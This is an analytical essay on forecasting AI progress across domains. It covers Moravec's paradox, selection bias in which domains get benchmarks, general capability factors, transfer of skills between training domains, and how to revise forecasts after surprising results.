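Warehouses are an example of the opposite situation. Amazon's Vulcan robot picks and stows items ranging from books to bags of sweets. It works in an area without people and calls for help in the rare cases when it can't handle an item, so mistakes have minor consequences. Rivière and Denain classify this kind of picking as in commercial production, and roboticists they interviewed put its reliability above 99%. A car on a public road, by contrast, can't be fenced off from the people it might hit.

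Domains where errors do little harm don't always improve quickly. A badly folded shirt harms nobody, but Rivière and Denain found that laundry robots were only approaching real-world use. Mathematics can look like another exception because one wrong step ruins a proof, but a wrong proof is harmless if a checker rejects it. The harm comes from errors nobody catches in time, so this explanation overlaps with how easy the work is to check. It also affects deployment more than test scores, so forecasters can give it little weight when predicting benchmark results.

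### Contact with the physical world

In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers and intelligence tests but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that evolution has had far longer to refine movement and perception than abstract reasoning.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, develops this into a fuller argument:

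1. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take about 100 terabytes to describe. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte, so evolution can't have stored an adult's skills in it. It could only shape how the brain is built and how it learns.
2. By the age of 30, a brain has performed roughly 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Leading AI systems use at least as much computation and far more data.
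3. Where people still do better, the brain must therefore have better algorithms.
4. Evolution would have improved those algorithms most for skills that are very old and that strongly affected survival, which mainly means perception and movement.

Erdil also suggests identifying such skills by how much people differ in them. People should differ little in a skill that evolution has heavily optimised. The best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones, which suggests that evolution has not heavily optimised mathematical ability. He therefore expected mathematical research, software engineering and some kinds of art to be automated before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

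Almost two years later, mathematics and coding are well ahead of manipulation, as he predicted. *RoboDojo* is especially good evidence because it compares people and AI controlling the same type of robot. Poor hardware therefore can't explain the gap on those tasks, though this doesn't show that evolution caused it.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would require a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for AI. Researchers mostly ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to confirm the paradox whether or not it holds in general.

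Narayanan's best counterexample to Moravec's paradox is computer vision. People cited it as proof of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning dated from the 1980s but needed graphics processors to work well. Nobody could have predicted from the paradox when that delay would end, and Narayanan warns that people now take false comfort from it about robots.

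Erdil is also sceptical that AI can reason well in open-ended fields such as law, where it can't get quick and accurate feedback on millions of attempts. Recent progress in mathematics doesn't settle whether he is right, because mathematics does provide that kind of feedback. His argument is a reasonable guide to which domains will improve first, but a poor guide to when they will improve.

The physical lag may also shrink as general models improve. When Anthropic tested chat models with no robotics training on controlling several kinds of robot, the composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic adds that scores depend as much on the robot and its control interface as on the model, so a tripled score doesn't mean that robots in general became three times as capable.

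AI's ability to help with physical work can lag behind its knowledge, even when humans do the work by hand. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference of about one person. At the time, AI models already scored highly on written biology tests.

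The trial is weaker evidence of no benefit than these figures suggest. So few people finished in either group that it could have missed a moderate effect, and the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, so it can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. It does show that a forecaster shouldn't convert a score on a written test directly into a prediction about laboratory work.

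### Developers' investment

Developers choose where to spend money and effort, which can offset a domain's other disadvantages. They can pay people to produce missing data, build better simulators, or hire staff to work on a single skill. Progress in a domain should therefore speed up after companies start investing in it, often before the public sees any results.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, gives mixed evidence for the view that domains improve faster when companies focus on them. According to Epoch AI, many companies optimised their models for it, and some people's job was to raise the score. But in 2025 the odds of success on it rose only 1.7-fold, compared with more than eightfold on Cybench, a cybersecurity test where companies had less reason to advertise high scores. Flawed tasks may have held back the SWE-bench score, so this comparison doesn't show that the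 effort was wasted.

Companies have spent billions of dollars on self-driving cars over many years without meeting their own target dates. Investment is also partly a result of progress, because companies fund products that seem close to ready. A surge of funding is therefore useful evidence that insiders expect progress, but insiders can be wrong, as car executives were about self-driving.

### Whether computer use caught up

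Computer use started far behind coding but has most of the features that help a domain improve quickly. A program can check the result of a task, many virtual computers can run at once, and a mistake on a test machine does no harm. In mid-2025, when computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for coding, METR said it had too few domains with short horizons to know whether they would catch up or stagnate.

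The best score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, matching the human success rate. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, had expected more than 85% when the record was 42.5%. Fast gains may have been possible because systems had one specific weakness, inaccurate mouse clicks, which were involved in 75% of the failures that OSWorld's creators examined. METR doubts that this is the whole explanation, because systems also did badly on WebArena, where they can read a page's structure instead of looking at an image.

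Matching people on OSWorld is different from catching up with coding, because most OSWorld tasks are short. We can estimate the gap with METR's formula if we assume a slope of 0.6 and treat every task as taking about two and a half minutes, the typical length after METR's correction for human failures.

| | Start of 2025 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld record | 24.5% | 72.6% |
| Implied horizon for computer use | 42 seconds | 8 minutes |
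| Horizon for software tasks | 40 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Software horizon divided by computer-use horizon | 57 | 40 |

By this estimate, the computer-use horizon doubled about 3.5 times during the year and the software horizon doubled 3 times. Computer use kept up with software, a fast-moving domain, but most of the gap between them remained. The difference between 57 and 40 is too small to mean much, because the estimate assumes the slope and uses a single task length to represent the whole benchmark.

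A harder version of OSWorld followed in 2026, so scores on it don't directly continue this trend.

### Which domains get benchmarks

Most of what forecasters know about the pace of AI comes from domains that have benchmarks, and these are not a random sample. Wei says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four conditions, and that benchmarks that don't meet them would struggle to become popular. This weakens his own evidence, because if researchers only build tests with easily checked answers, every benchmark that AI masters will have them, whatever the cause of progress.

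METR points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. Researchers also tend to avoid domains where progress seems remote.

Suppose 30 of 100 domains are improving fast and the other 70 slowly. If researchers build benchmarks for 80% of the fast domains and 10% of the slow ones, they will cover 24 fast domains and 7 slow ones. Someone who looks only at benchmarks will conclude that 77% of domains are improving fast, when the true share is 30%.

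The choice of tasks can also make AI seem less capable than it is on most work. Some designers look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, such as many visual puzzles. Scores on these tests start misleadingly low, although they may later rise quickly.

Ho gives an older example of how much the choice of domain matters. Tamay Besiroglu calculated that if researchers had measured time horizons on chess, computers in the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or even days. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but chess skill was clearly a poor predictor of what computers could do in other domains.

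### A forecast for a domain with no trend

Many domains lack comparable results from several years, so forecasters have no trend to extend. They can still estimate AI's current performance, take plausible rates of improvement from other domains, and use the causes of faster or slower progress to judge how likely each rate is.

Suppose a small trial puts household robots' 50% time horizon at five minutes, a figure invented for this example. The slow rate could be the 0.6 doublings a year that METR measured for Tesla's software, and the fast rate could be the 3 a year typical of coding.

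Scarce data, slow trials and physical contact point to the slow rate. Investment, the limited harm from many household errors and the quick success on Holson's challenges point to the fast rate. A forecaster might give the slow rate a 70% chance and the fast rate 30%. These weights are a judgement. A formula that added up the causes would give false precision, partly because the causes overlap. The share of fast domains among existing benchmarks would be a poor starting point because of the selection described above.

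| Time from now | Slow growth (70%) | Fast growth (30%) | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 times | 8 times | 3.5 times |
| 2 years | 2.3 times | 64 times | 21 times |
| 3 years | 3.5 times | 512 times | 156 times |

After two years, the five-minute horizon would grow to about 11 minutes with slow growth and more than five hours with fast growth. Using the mean gives about an hour and three-quarters, which neither case produces. The most likely outcome is a robot that can barely clear a table, but someone who planned for the mean would expect one that can do a substantial household job.

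The mean also depends almost entirely on the less likely case, fast growth, which contributes 19 of the 21. Lowering the probability of fast growth from 30% to 20% reduces the mean to about 15. Averaging the growth rates instead gives a factor of about 6, or half an hour, which doesn't describe either case any better.

The forecast should therefore give both a 70% chance of roughly 11 minutes and a 30% chance of roughly five hours. Readers can also use these probabilities to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the horizon will exceed one hour in two years (about a 30% chance).

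Using two exact rates is a simplification. A full forecast would put a range around each and allow for growth between the two, no growth at all, and a starting level that is wrong by a factor of two or more. For example, an intermediate rate of 1.5 doublings a year would multiply the starting level by 8 after two years, to 40 minutes.

Forecasters should keep some probability on fast progress even when every known cause suggests slow progress. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* describes a 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne, who assumed that computers could take over a task only if programmers could plan explicitly for every contingency. Models that learn from data without such planning proved that assumption wrong. Present obstacles are a reason to expect slow progress, but a new method can remove several of them at once.

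## Whether progress in one domain predicts progress in another

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. A single number per model, which researchers call a general capability factor, accounts for much of the variation in their scores. To decide whether unexpected progress in mathematics should raise forecasts for coding, computer use and perhaps driving, a forecaster needs to know whether forecasts in different domains tend to be wrong in the same direction. The general capability factor instead describes how models differ from one another.

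### How to extract a general capability factor

The usual method, principal component analysis, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. An analyst rescales the columns so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first.

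The first four columns of this table are an invented example, and the last two show the result.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Computer use | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 30% | 30% | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| B | 40% | 50% | 10% | −1.3 | +0.6 |
| C | 60% | 90% | 50% | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| D | 80% | 70% | 70% | +1.8 | −0.6 |

Mathematics scores have a correlation of 0.8 with both coding and computer use scores, which have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. The first component is close to a plain average of the three benchmarks, with weights of 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 for each of the others. It accounts for 82% of the variation in the table and serves as the general capability factor. The second component accounts for another 13% and is the difference between coding and computer use. Models B and C are relatively better at coding, and A and D at computer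 use.

If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K. For three benchmarks with the example's average correlation of 0.73, the share is again 82%. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of describing high correlations and doesn't explain them.

Real tables have many gaps, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 39 benchmarks, deals with the gaps by building on Ho and colleagues' method of fitting a curve for each one. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

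predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the slope is 0.1 per point, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, and one 20 points above scores 88%.

Epoch AI infers each test's difficulty from models that have taken several of the same tests. If those models score 80% on one test and 20% on another, the second is harder, and Epoch AI can still place a new model on the scale if it has taken only the second. Epoch AI can also compare models from different years, after the older tests have saturated. It set the scale's arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling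 of METR's time horizon.

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160. But Epoch AI scales the domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so seeing the mathematics and software indices rise together is not evidence that the two domains improve at the same rate.

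### How closely scores agree

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, using a rank correlation where 1 means the order is identical and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (15 in the detailed analysis). It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

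If scores are roughly bell-shaped, these correlations imply that a model that beats another on one coding test will also beat it on a second coding test about 80% of the time. That is only slightly more often than it will win on a test from another category, which is about 75% of the time.

Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. Five models ranked at random on two tests would show a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so the correlation for any single pair can be very unreliable.

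The wide range of release dates is a larger problem. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations even if current models differ in what they do well.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a model's release date alone accounted for 47% of the variation in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Two tests with those trends would have a correlation of about 0.58 even if they had nothing else in common.

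In Krakauer's analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation in the original scores. After he removed the time trend by subtracting the score expected from each model's release date, it still explained 77% of the remaining variation. Models that score unusually well for their date on one of these tests therefore usually score well for their date on the others. This is better evidence of a common factor than the original correlations, though all five are standard written tests.

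### The second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also reports a principal component analysis of the scores behind Epoch's index. The first component explained about half the variation, leaving the rest to noise and more specific skills. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond among the benchmarks listed.

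The second component was much smaller. It had positive weights for agentic tests (in which a model carries out a task over many steps), including OSWorld and a simulated office job, and negative weights for vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models on it were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

This component was only slightly larger than expected from random data, so it could be due to chance. But it matches Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and it resembles the later split between GPT-6 Astra, which leads in mathematics, and Claude Fable 5.1, which leads in software.

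Epoch AI had to fill the gaps in its table before running the analysis, so it estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. Such estimates can make the table look more regular than complete testing would, so the sizes of both components are approximate.

### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons a single factor explains so much. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes their models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many abilities that developers have to improve separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that do many things, so developers pay to improve all of them.

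Benchmark scores can look the same whether or not a general ability drives progress across domains, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Early language models support the idea that one does. Developers trained them only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet the models overtook specialised systems on a wide range of language tasks. More recently, in Anthropic's robot tests, later chat models controlled robots much better than earlier ones without any robotics training.

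AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of Go and could do nothing else, supports the contingent explanation. So does the Claudiness component, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training tasks for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if improvement in one area reliably carried over to all the others. Epoch AI thinks none of this is conclusive. For example, companies might buy specialised training tasks and find that the resulting skills carry over widely.

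A better test would use a skill that no developer has trained for. Scores that followed the models' general index would support the deep explanation, while scores unrelated to it would support the contingent one. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't be sure that a task is new to the models. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention than tests on which they do well, which could make AI abilities look more separate than they are.

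Learning from experience may be an ability that general AI progress doesn't predict. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which tests this ability with a complex board game, and reports that AI systems struggle. A low average score doesn't settle the question, because models with a higher general index might still do better at the game.

In a deep world, an unexpectedly strong result in mathematics means the underlying ability has grown faster than expected, so forecasts for other domains should rise too. In a contingent world, it may mean only that developers spent more on mathematics. But developers fund many skills from the same budget. If that budget doubles or computing becomes cheaper, several domains could exceed their forecasts at once, even if no skill carries over to another. A cut in funding would slow them all.

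### Whether the common factor is weakening

Krakauer grouped models into four periods and analyzed each period separately, using MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K, MATH (contest mathematics) and HumanEval (short coding problems).

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
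| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He interprets the decline after early 2024 as specialisation. When every company mainly built larger models, all skills improved together. Reasoning models then improved more at solving hard problems than at recalling facts. If he is right, a surprise in mathematics is weaker evidence about other domains now than it was in 2023.

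The last row is weak evidence, however. With only four models, the first component would explain roughly 60% of the variance by chance even if the four benchmarks were unrelated. Several of the tests were also close to saturation by then, so the remaining differences may have been mostly noise. When Krakauer instead added each new model to all the earlier ones, the first component never fell below 90%. He acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

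Krakauer also subtracted the common factor from his five-benchmark table and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The common factor was almost a plain average of the five tests, so what remains after subtracting it has to sum to about zero, which alone forces the average correlation to about −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence that models trade one skill for another. The pairs that stayed positively correlated, MATH with GPQA Diamond and GSM8K with HumanEval, are more informative, because the subtraction doesn't determine which pairs stay positive.

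The common factor may also partly reflect model size. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found an average rank correlation of 0.64 among 19 varied reasoning tasks. It fell to 0.48 once he controlled for the number of parameters (adjustable values) in each model.

A standard factor analysis of Kearns's data produced one factor with 72% of the shared variation. His own analysis, which included model size and assumed S-shaped score curves, produced three factors with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns attributes the improvement over the standard analysis partly to including size. But a version with the S-shaped curves and without size produced almost the same three shares, so the curves seem to explain most of the difference between finding one factor and finding three. Two analysts with the same scores can therefore disagree about whether there is one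 main ability or several.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. The data fitted a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, and this relationship was very stable. Tuning could move skills in opposite directions. Instruction tuning was associated with higher scores on the instruction-following factor and lower scores on the story-reasoning factor, although the second effect was less reliable. Many of the models are variants of a few originals, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

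Given these results, a forecaster needs to know what caused a surprise. If scores rise because companies train larger models than expected, many domains should improve, but tuning for one skill may not improve others and could even make them worse.

A single factor also works poorly when people and models are scored on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index therefore scores each test-taker on four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests. These four scores predict omitted results better than a single number does. But only 6% of the results in the extension's table are filled in, and repeated runs produced different abilities until its developers added assumptions,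 such as that a new model usually improves on its predecessor.

### Training in one domain and testing in another

*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether skills carry over between domains. The study used reinforcement learning to train copies of a small language model with 4 billion parameters, each on 5,000 problems from one domain, and then tested every copy in all four domains. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

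| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model improved at mathematics by about the same amount whatever it was trained on, but it improved greatly at logic and puzzles only when it was trained on them. Yang and colleagues suspect that the original model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, so almost any further training in reasoning brought out what it had learned. It had probably been trained on far fewer logic problems and puzzles, so it had to learn those skills from the new training.

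The gains in science are harder to interpret. The test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at 8% to 11%, so it was probably failing to give usable answers to many questions. After training on mathematics it reached 19.6%, still below the guessing level. It may have learned to give usable answers without learning much science.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a similar pattern with models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, coding and science improved after training in other domains. Logic, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables needed training in the same domain to improve. The researchers continued each training run until scores stopped rising, to reduce the chance that the gains came only from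 learning to follow the test's instructions. The agreement between the two experiments makes the pattern more likely to be real.

Training a model in one domain can also make it worse in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they reversed the order, its science score reached 40.8%. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often reduced coding performance. This is surprising because *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports that models use similar kinds of reasoning steps in mathematics and coding, but similar reasoning may not be enough for a skill to carry over.

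Other results are more favourable to the deep explanation. According to *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though they did poorly on the games.

The companies that build leading models train them on many domains together, which may avoid some of the harm. Yang and colleagues compared a model trained on mathematics, science and logic together with separate models trained on each domain alone. The combined model scored slightly lower in mathematics (80% versus 83%) but higher in science (40% versus 38%) and logic (95% versus 88%).

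These experiments favour a position between the two worlds, in which some skills carry over, but unevenly, and more easily to domains the model already knows. Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction. Logic training raised mathematics scores by 24 points, while mathematics training raised logic scores by only 9. A correlation between two benchmarks is the same in both directions, so it can't show this difference. All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and skills might carry over more widely in larger models.

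### Correlated scores and correlated errors

Even a perfect correlation between scores wouldn't be enough for a forecaster to know how to respond to a surprise. Suppose someone forecasts the best scores in two domains each year.

| Year | Mathematics forecast | Mathematics result | Error | Coding forecast | Coding result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 20% | +4 | 6% | 10% | +4 |
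| 2 | 36% | 40% | +4 | 34% | 30% | −4 |
| 3 | 64% | 60% | −4 | 46% | 50% | +4 |
| 4 | 84% | 80% | −4 | 74% | 70% | −4 |

Both results rise by 20 points a year, so the correlation between them is 1, but the correlation between their forecast errors is zero. When mathematics exceeds its forecast, coding is equally likely to be above or below its own. The forecaster already expected both scores to rise, so only the errors provide new information. Because those errors are uncorrelated in this example, a surprise in mathematics is no reason to change the coding forecast.

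Forecast errors in two domains can also be correlated when models' scores in those domains are not. Today's models might rank in completely different orders on mathematics and coding, but a new training method could still push the best score in both domains above its forecast. Whether the errors are correlated depends on whether the domains share the causes that forecasters fail to predict, such as a jump in spending, a shortage of chips or a better training method.

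In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters and experts both erred in the same direction on all four AI questions, but errors in the 2025 AI Digest survey varied much more. The table uses the scores in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column divides the actual odds of success by the odds implied by the median forecast, so a value above 1 means the forecast was too low.

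| Benchmark | Error of the median forecast | Actual odds ÷ forecast odds |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 20 points too low | 2.8 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 12.6 points too low | 1.8 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 0.7 points too low | 1.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 7.1 points too high | 0.58 |

The forecast for RE-Bench was also nearly exact. Epoch AI says that scores on these benchmarks are quite correlated across models, yet the forecasts ranged from far too low to too high. Someone who raised the coding forecast after seeing only the Cybench result would have made it less accurate. Flawed problems may have held down the SWE-bench score, but a forecaster who updates on benchmark results has to allow for such flaws too.

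Neither survey is strong evidence about the true correlation of errors. If errors were independent and each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, four out of four forecasts would still miss in the same direction one time in eight. In the 2025 survey, four of the five medians were too low, and under the same assumptions a split at least that one-sided would occur three times in eight. The results are therefore compatible with either independent or moderately correlated errors.

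The 2022 forecasts may have missed in the same direction on all four questions because the forecasters were too cautious about AI in general, or because one unexpected advance in language models affected all four. General caution would be a reason to correct every forecast made the same way, while a single advance would be a reason to change only the forecasts for domains where it helps. Four errors from one tournament aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

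Estimating the correlation reliably requires many pairs of forecast errors from the same two domains. About 30 independent pairs would usually be enough to distinguish a true correlation of 0.5 from zero. An annual survey with one forecast per domain would take 30 years to produce them. Quarterly forecasts would be faster, but consecutive quarters often share new models, so 30 quarterly pairs would carry less information than 30 independent ones.

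There is even less evidence about driving and robotics. The correlations and training experiments above come from language models tested at a computer, so neither the median of 0.73 nor the general factor applies to driverless cars or robots. Better language models might help a robot plan its work, and cheaper computing could help develop both robots and driverless cars. But a taxi company would still need permission to operate in a new city, and a robot would still need recordings of how to grip a plug. Until someone collects forecast errors for driving and robotics too, a forecaster has to judge how many causes these domains share with coding or mathematics, and should treat any figure for the correlation as a guess.

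## Revising expectations after a surprise

When a result falls in the tails of a forecast, the forecaster has to decide which expectations to change and by how much. It helps to ask four questions in order:

1. Did the test or the computing budget change?
2. Could the result be noise?
3. Is it a level shift (a one-off jump after which the old pace resumes) or a rate change (a lasting change of pace)?
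4. Do other domains share the cause?

Checking first whether the test changed saves work, because if that explains the result, there is no jump in ability to classify and no reason to revise forecasts for other domains.

### Checking the measurement

Suppose a forecaster expects a time horizon to grow from 1 hour to 2 hours in six months, but it reaches 4, and the testers let the new system use ten times as much computing per task as the old one. They can check how much the extra computing mattered by rerunning the old system with the same amount. If the old system's horizon rises from 1 hour to 2, then with equal computing the new system's horizon is only twice as long, as the forecaster expected. Someone forecasting the best result with any amount of computing would still have to count the gain from the extra computing.

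The choice of tasks can have a similar effect. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports having underestimated AI on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. The forecaster had expected time horizons on these tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but the ratio now seems to be about 20. The extra factor of five is 2.3 doublings, or about nine months of progress at one doubling every four months. But on randomly selected work inside AI companies, horizons seem to be only a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. Someone who saw only the easily checked tasks would have thought all software work was nine months ahead of the forecast.

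Noise is harder to rule out when a test is nearly saturated. In January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was just under 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. A month later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Steady growth towards her median would have produced a horizon of 6 to 7 hours by then, but METR's estimate was too imprecise to show that her forecast was off course.

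Cotra therefore looked at other evidence, as she explains in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). The model reliably solved four of the 19 longest software tasks, and agents elsewhere had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She raised her guess for the end-of-year time horizon to more than 100 hours. METR has since reported a horizon of about a working week, which supports her decision to abandon her 24-hour forecast, but 100 hours may prove too high.

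### Telling a level shift from a rate change

If the jump from 1 hour to 4 hours holds up under these checks, the forecaster has to decide how to project the horizon from there. The old forecast had it doubling every six months. If the jump was a level shift, the horizon would keep doubling every six months from its new, higher starting point. If the growth rate changed by the amount observed, the horizon would double every three months.

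| | At the surprise | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| Level shift | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
| Doubled rate | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |

After a level shift, progress stays six months ahead of the old forecast. With a doubled rate, the lead keeps growing.

The next result can help a lot in distinguishing a doubled rate from a level shift. Suppose results typically scatter around the true path by half a doubling. A reading of 16 hours, taken six months later, would then be about seven times as likely with a doubled rate as with a level shift. A forecaster who had thought the two equally likely should then give the doubled rate about an 88% chance. Until that result arrives, the forecast should include both paths with their probabilities.

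The cause of the surprise can also help forecasters judge whether to expect similar gains again. Developers can start using a neglected source of training data only once, but they may be able to increase their research budgets year after year.

The 2022 jump on the MATH benchmark looks like a level shift. Forecasters had expected the odds of a correct answer to double in a year, but the odds rose nearly fourteenfold. Over the next year the odds rose only 2.3-fold, so progress had returned to roughly the pace forecasters first expected, but from a much higher level.

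A more recent case suggests that progress has sped up. On 5 November 2026, METR published an 11-week investigation of research inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimates more broadly that progress on well-defined tasks has become roughly twice as fast, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

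The total gain over a year can't show whether progress sped up or jumped once. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year, it would gain 30 points in a year at double speed, or in a year at normal speed with a single 15-point jump. The two cases differ in how the index moves during the year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its usual pace. METR also saw results for three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz thinks a single jump no longer fits the results.

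METR itself gives reasons for caution, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier years may also have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 15 points a year and the pace in the baseline period only 12, growth at 1.9 times the baseline would be about 1.5 times normal.

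Outsiders can't examine most of the strongest evidence, because Anthropic removed it from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions. He says the removed details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster.

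METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, with wide uncertainty, to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. If that is right, the faster pace could last or increase, because better models would keep speeding up the research. It would also affect many domains at once.

### How far one surprise should spread

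A simple model shows how much a surprise in one domain should change the forecast for another. Each domain's growth rate differs from its forecast for two reasons. One part of the difference is common to all the domains, such as a change in research spending. The other part belongs to that domain alone, such as a new source of training data for it. The measured rate also contains noise:

measured rate = expected rate + shared part + own part + noise

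Each part has a variance, the square of its standard deviation, which describes how much the forecaster thinks it could vary. If the parts are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the best revisions are:

change for another domain = surprise × shared variance / total variance

change for the same domain = surprise × (shared variance + own variance) / total variance

The total variance is the sum of the shared, domain-specific and noise variances. Only the shared part carries over to another domain, while the domain where the surprise occurred keeps everything except the noise.

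Suppose a forecaster expects 2 doublings a year in both mathematics and coding, and the actual figure for mathematics is 3.5. The surprise is 1.5 doublings. The table gives the revised forecasts under two sets of invented variances.

| | Mostly separate causes | Mostly shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 0.25 | 1 |
| Own variance | 1 | 0.25 |
| Noise variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| New forecast for mathematics | 3.25 | 3.25 |
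| New forecast for coding | 2.25 | 3.0 |

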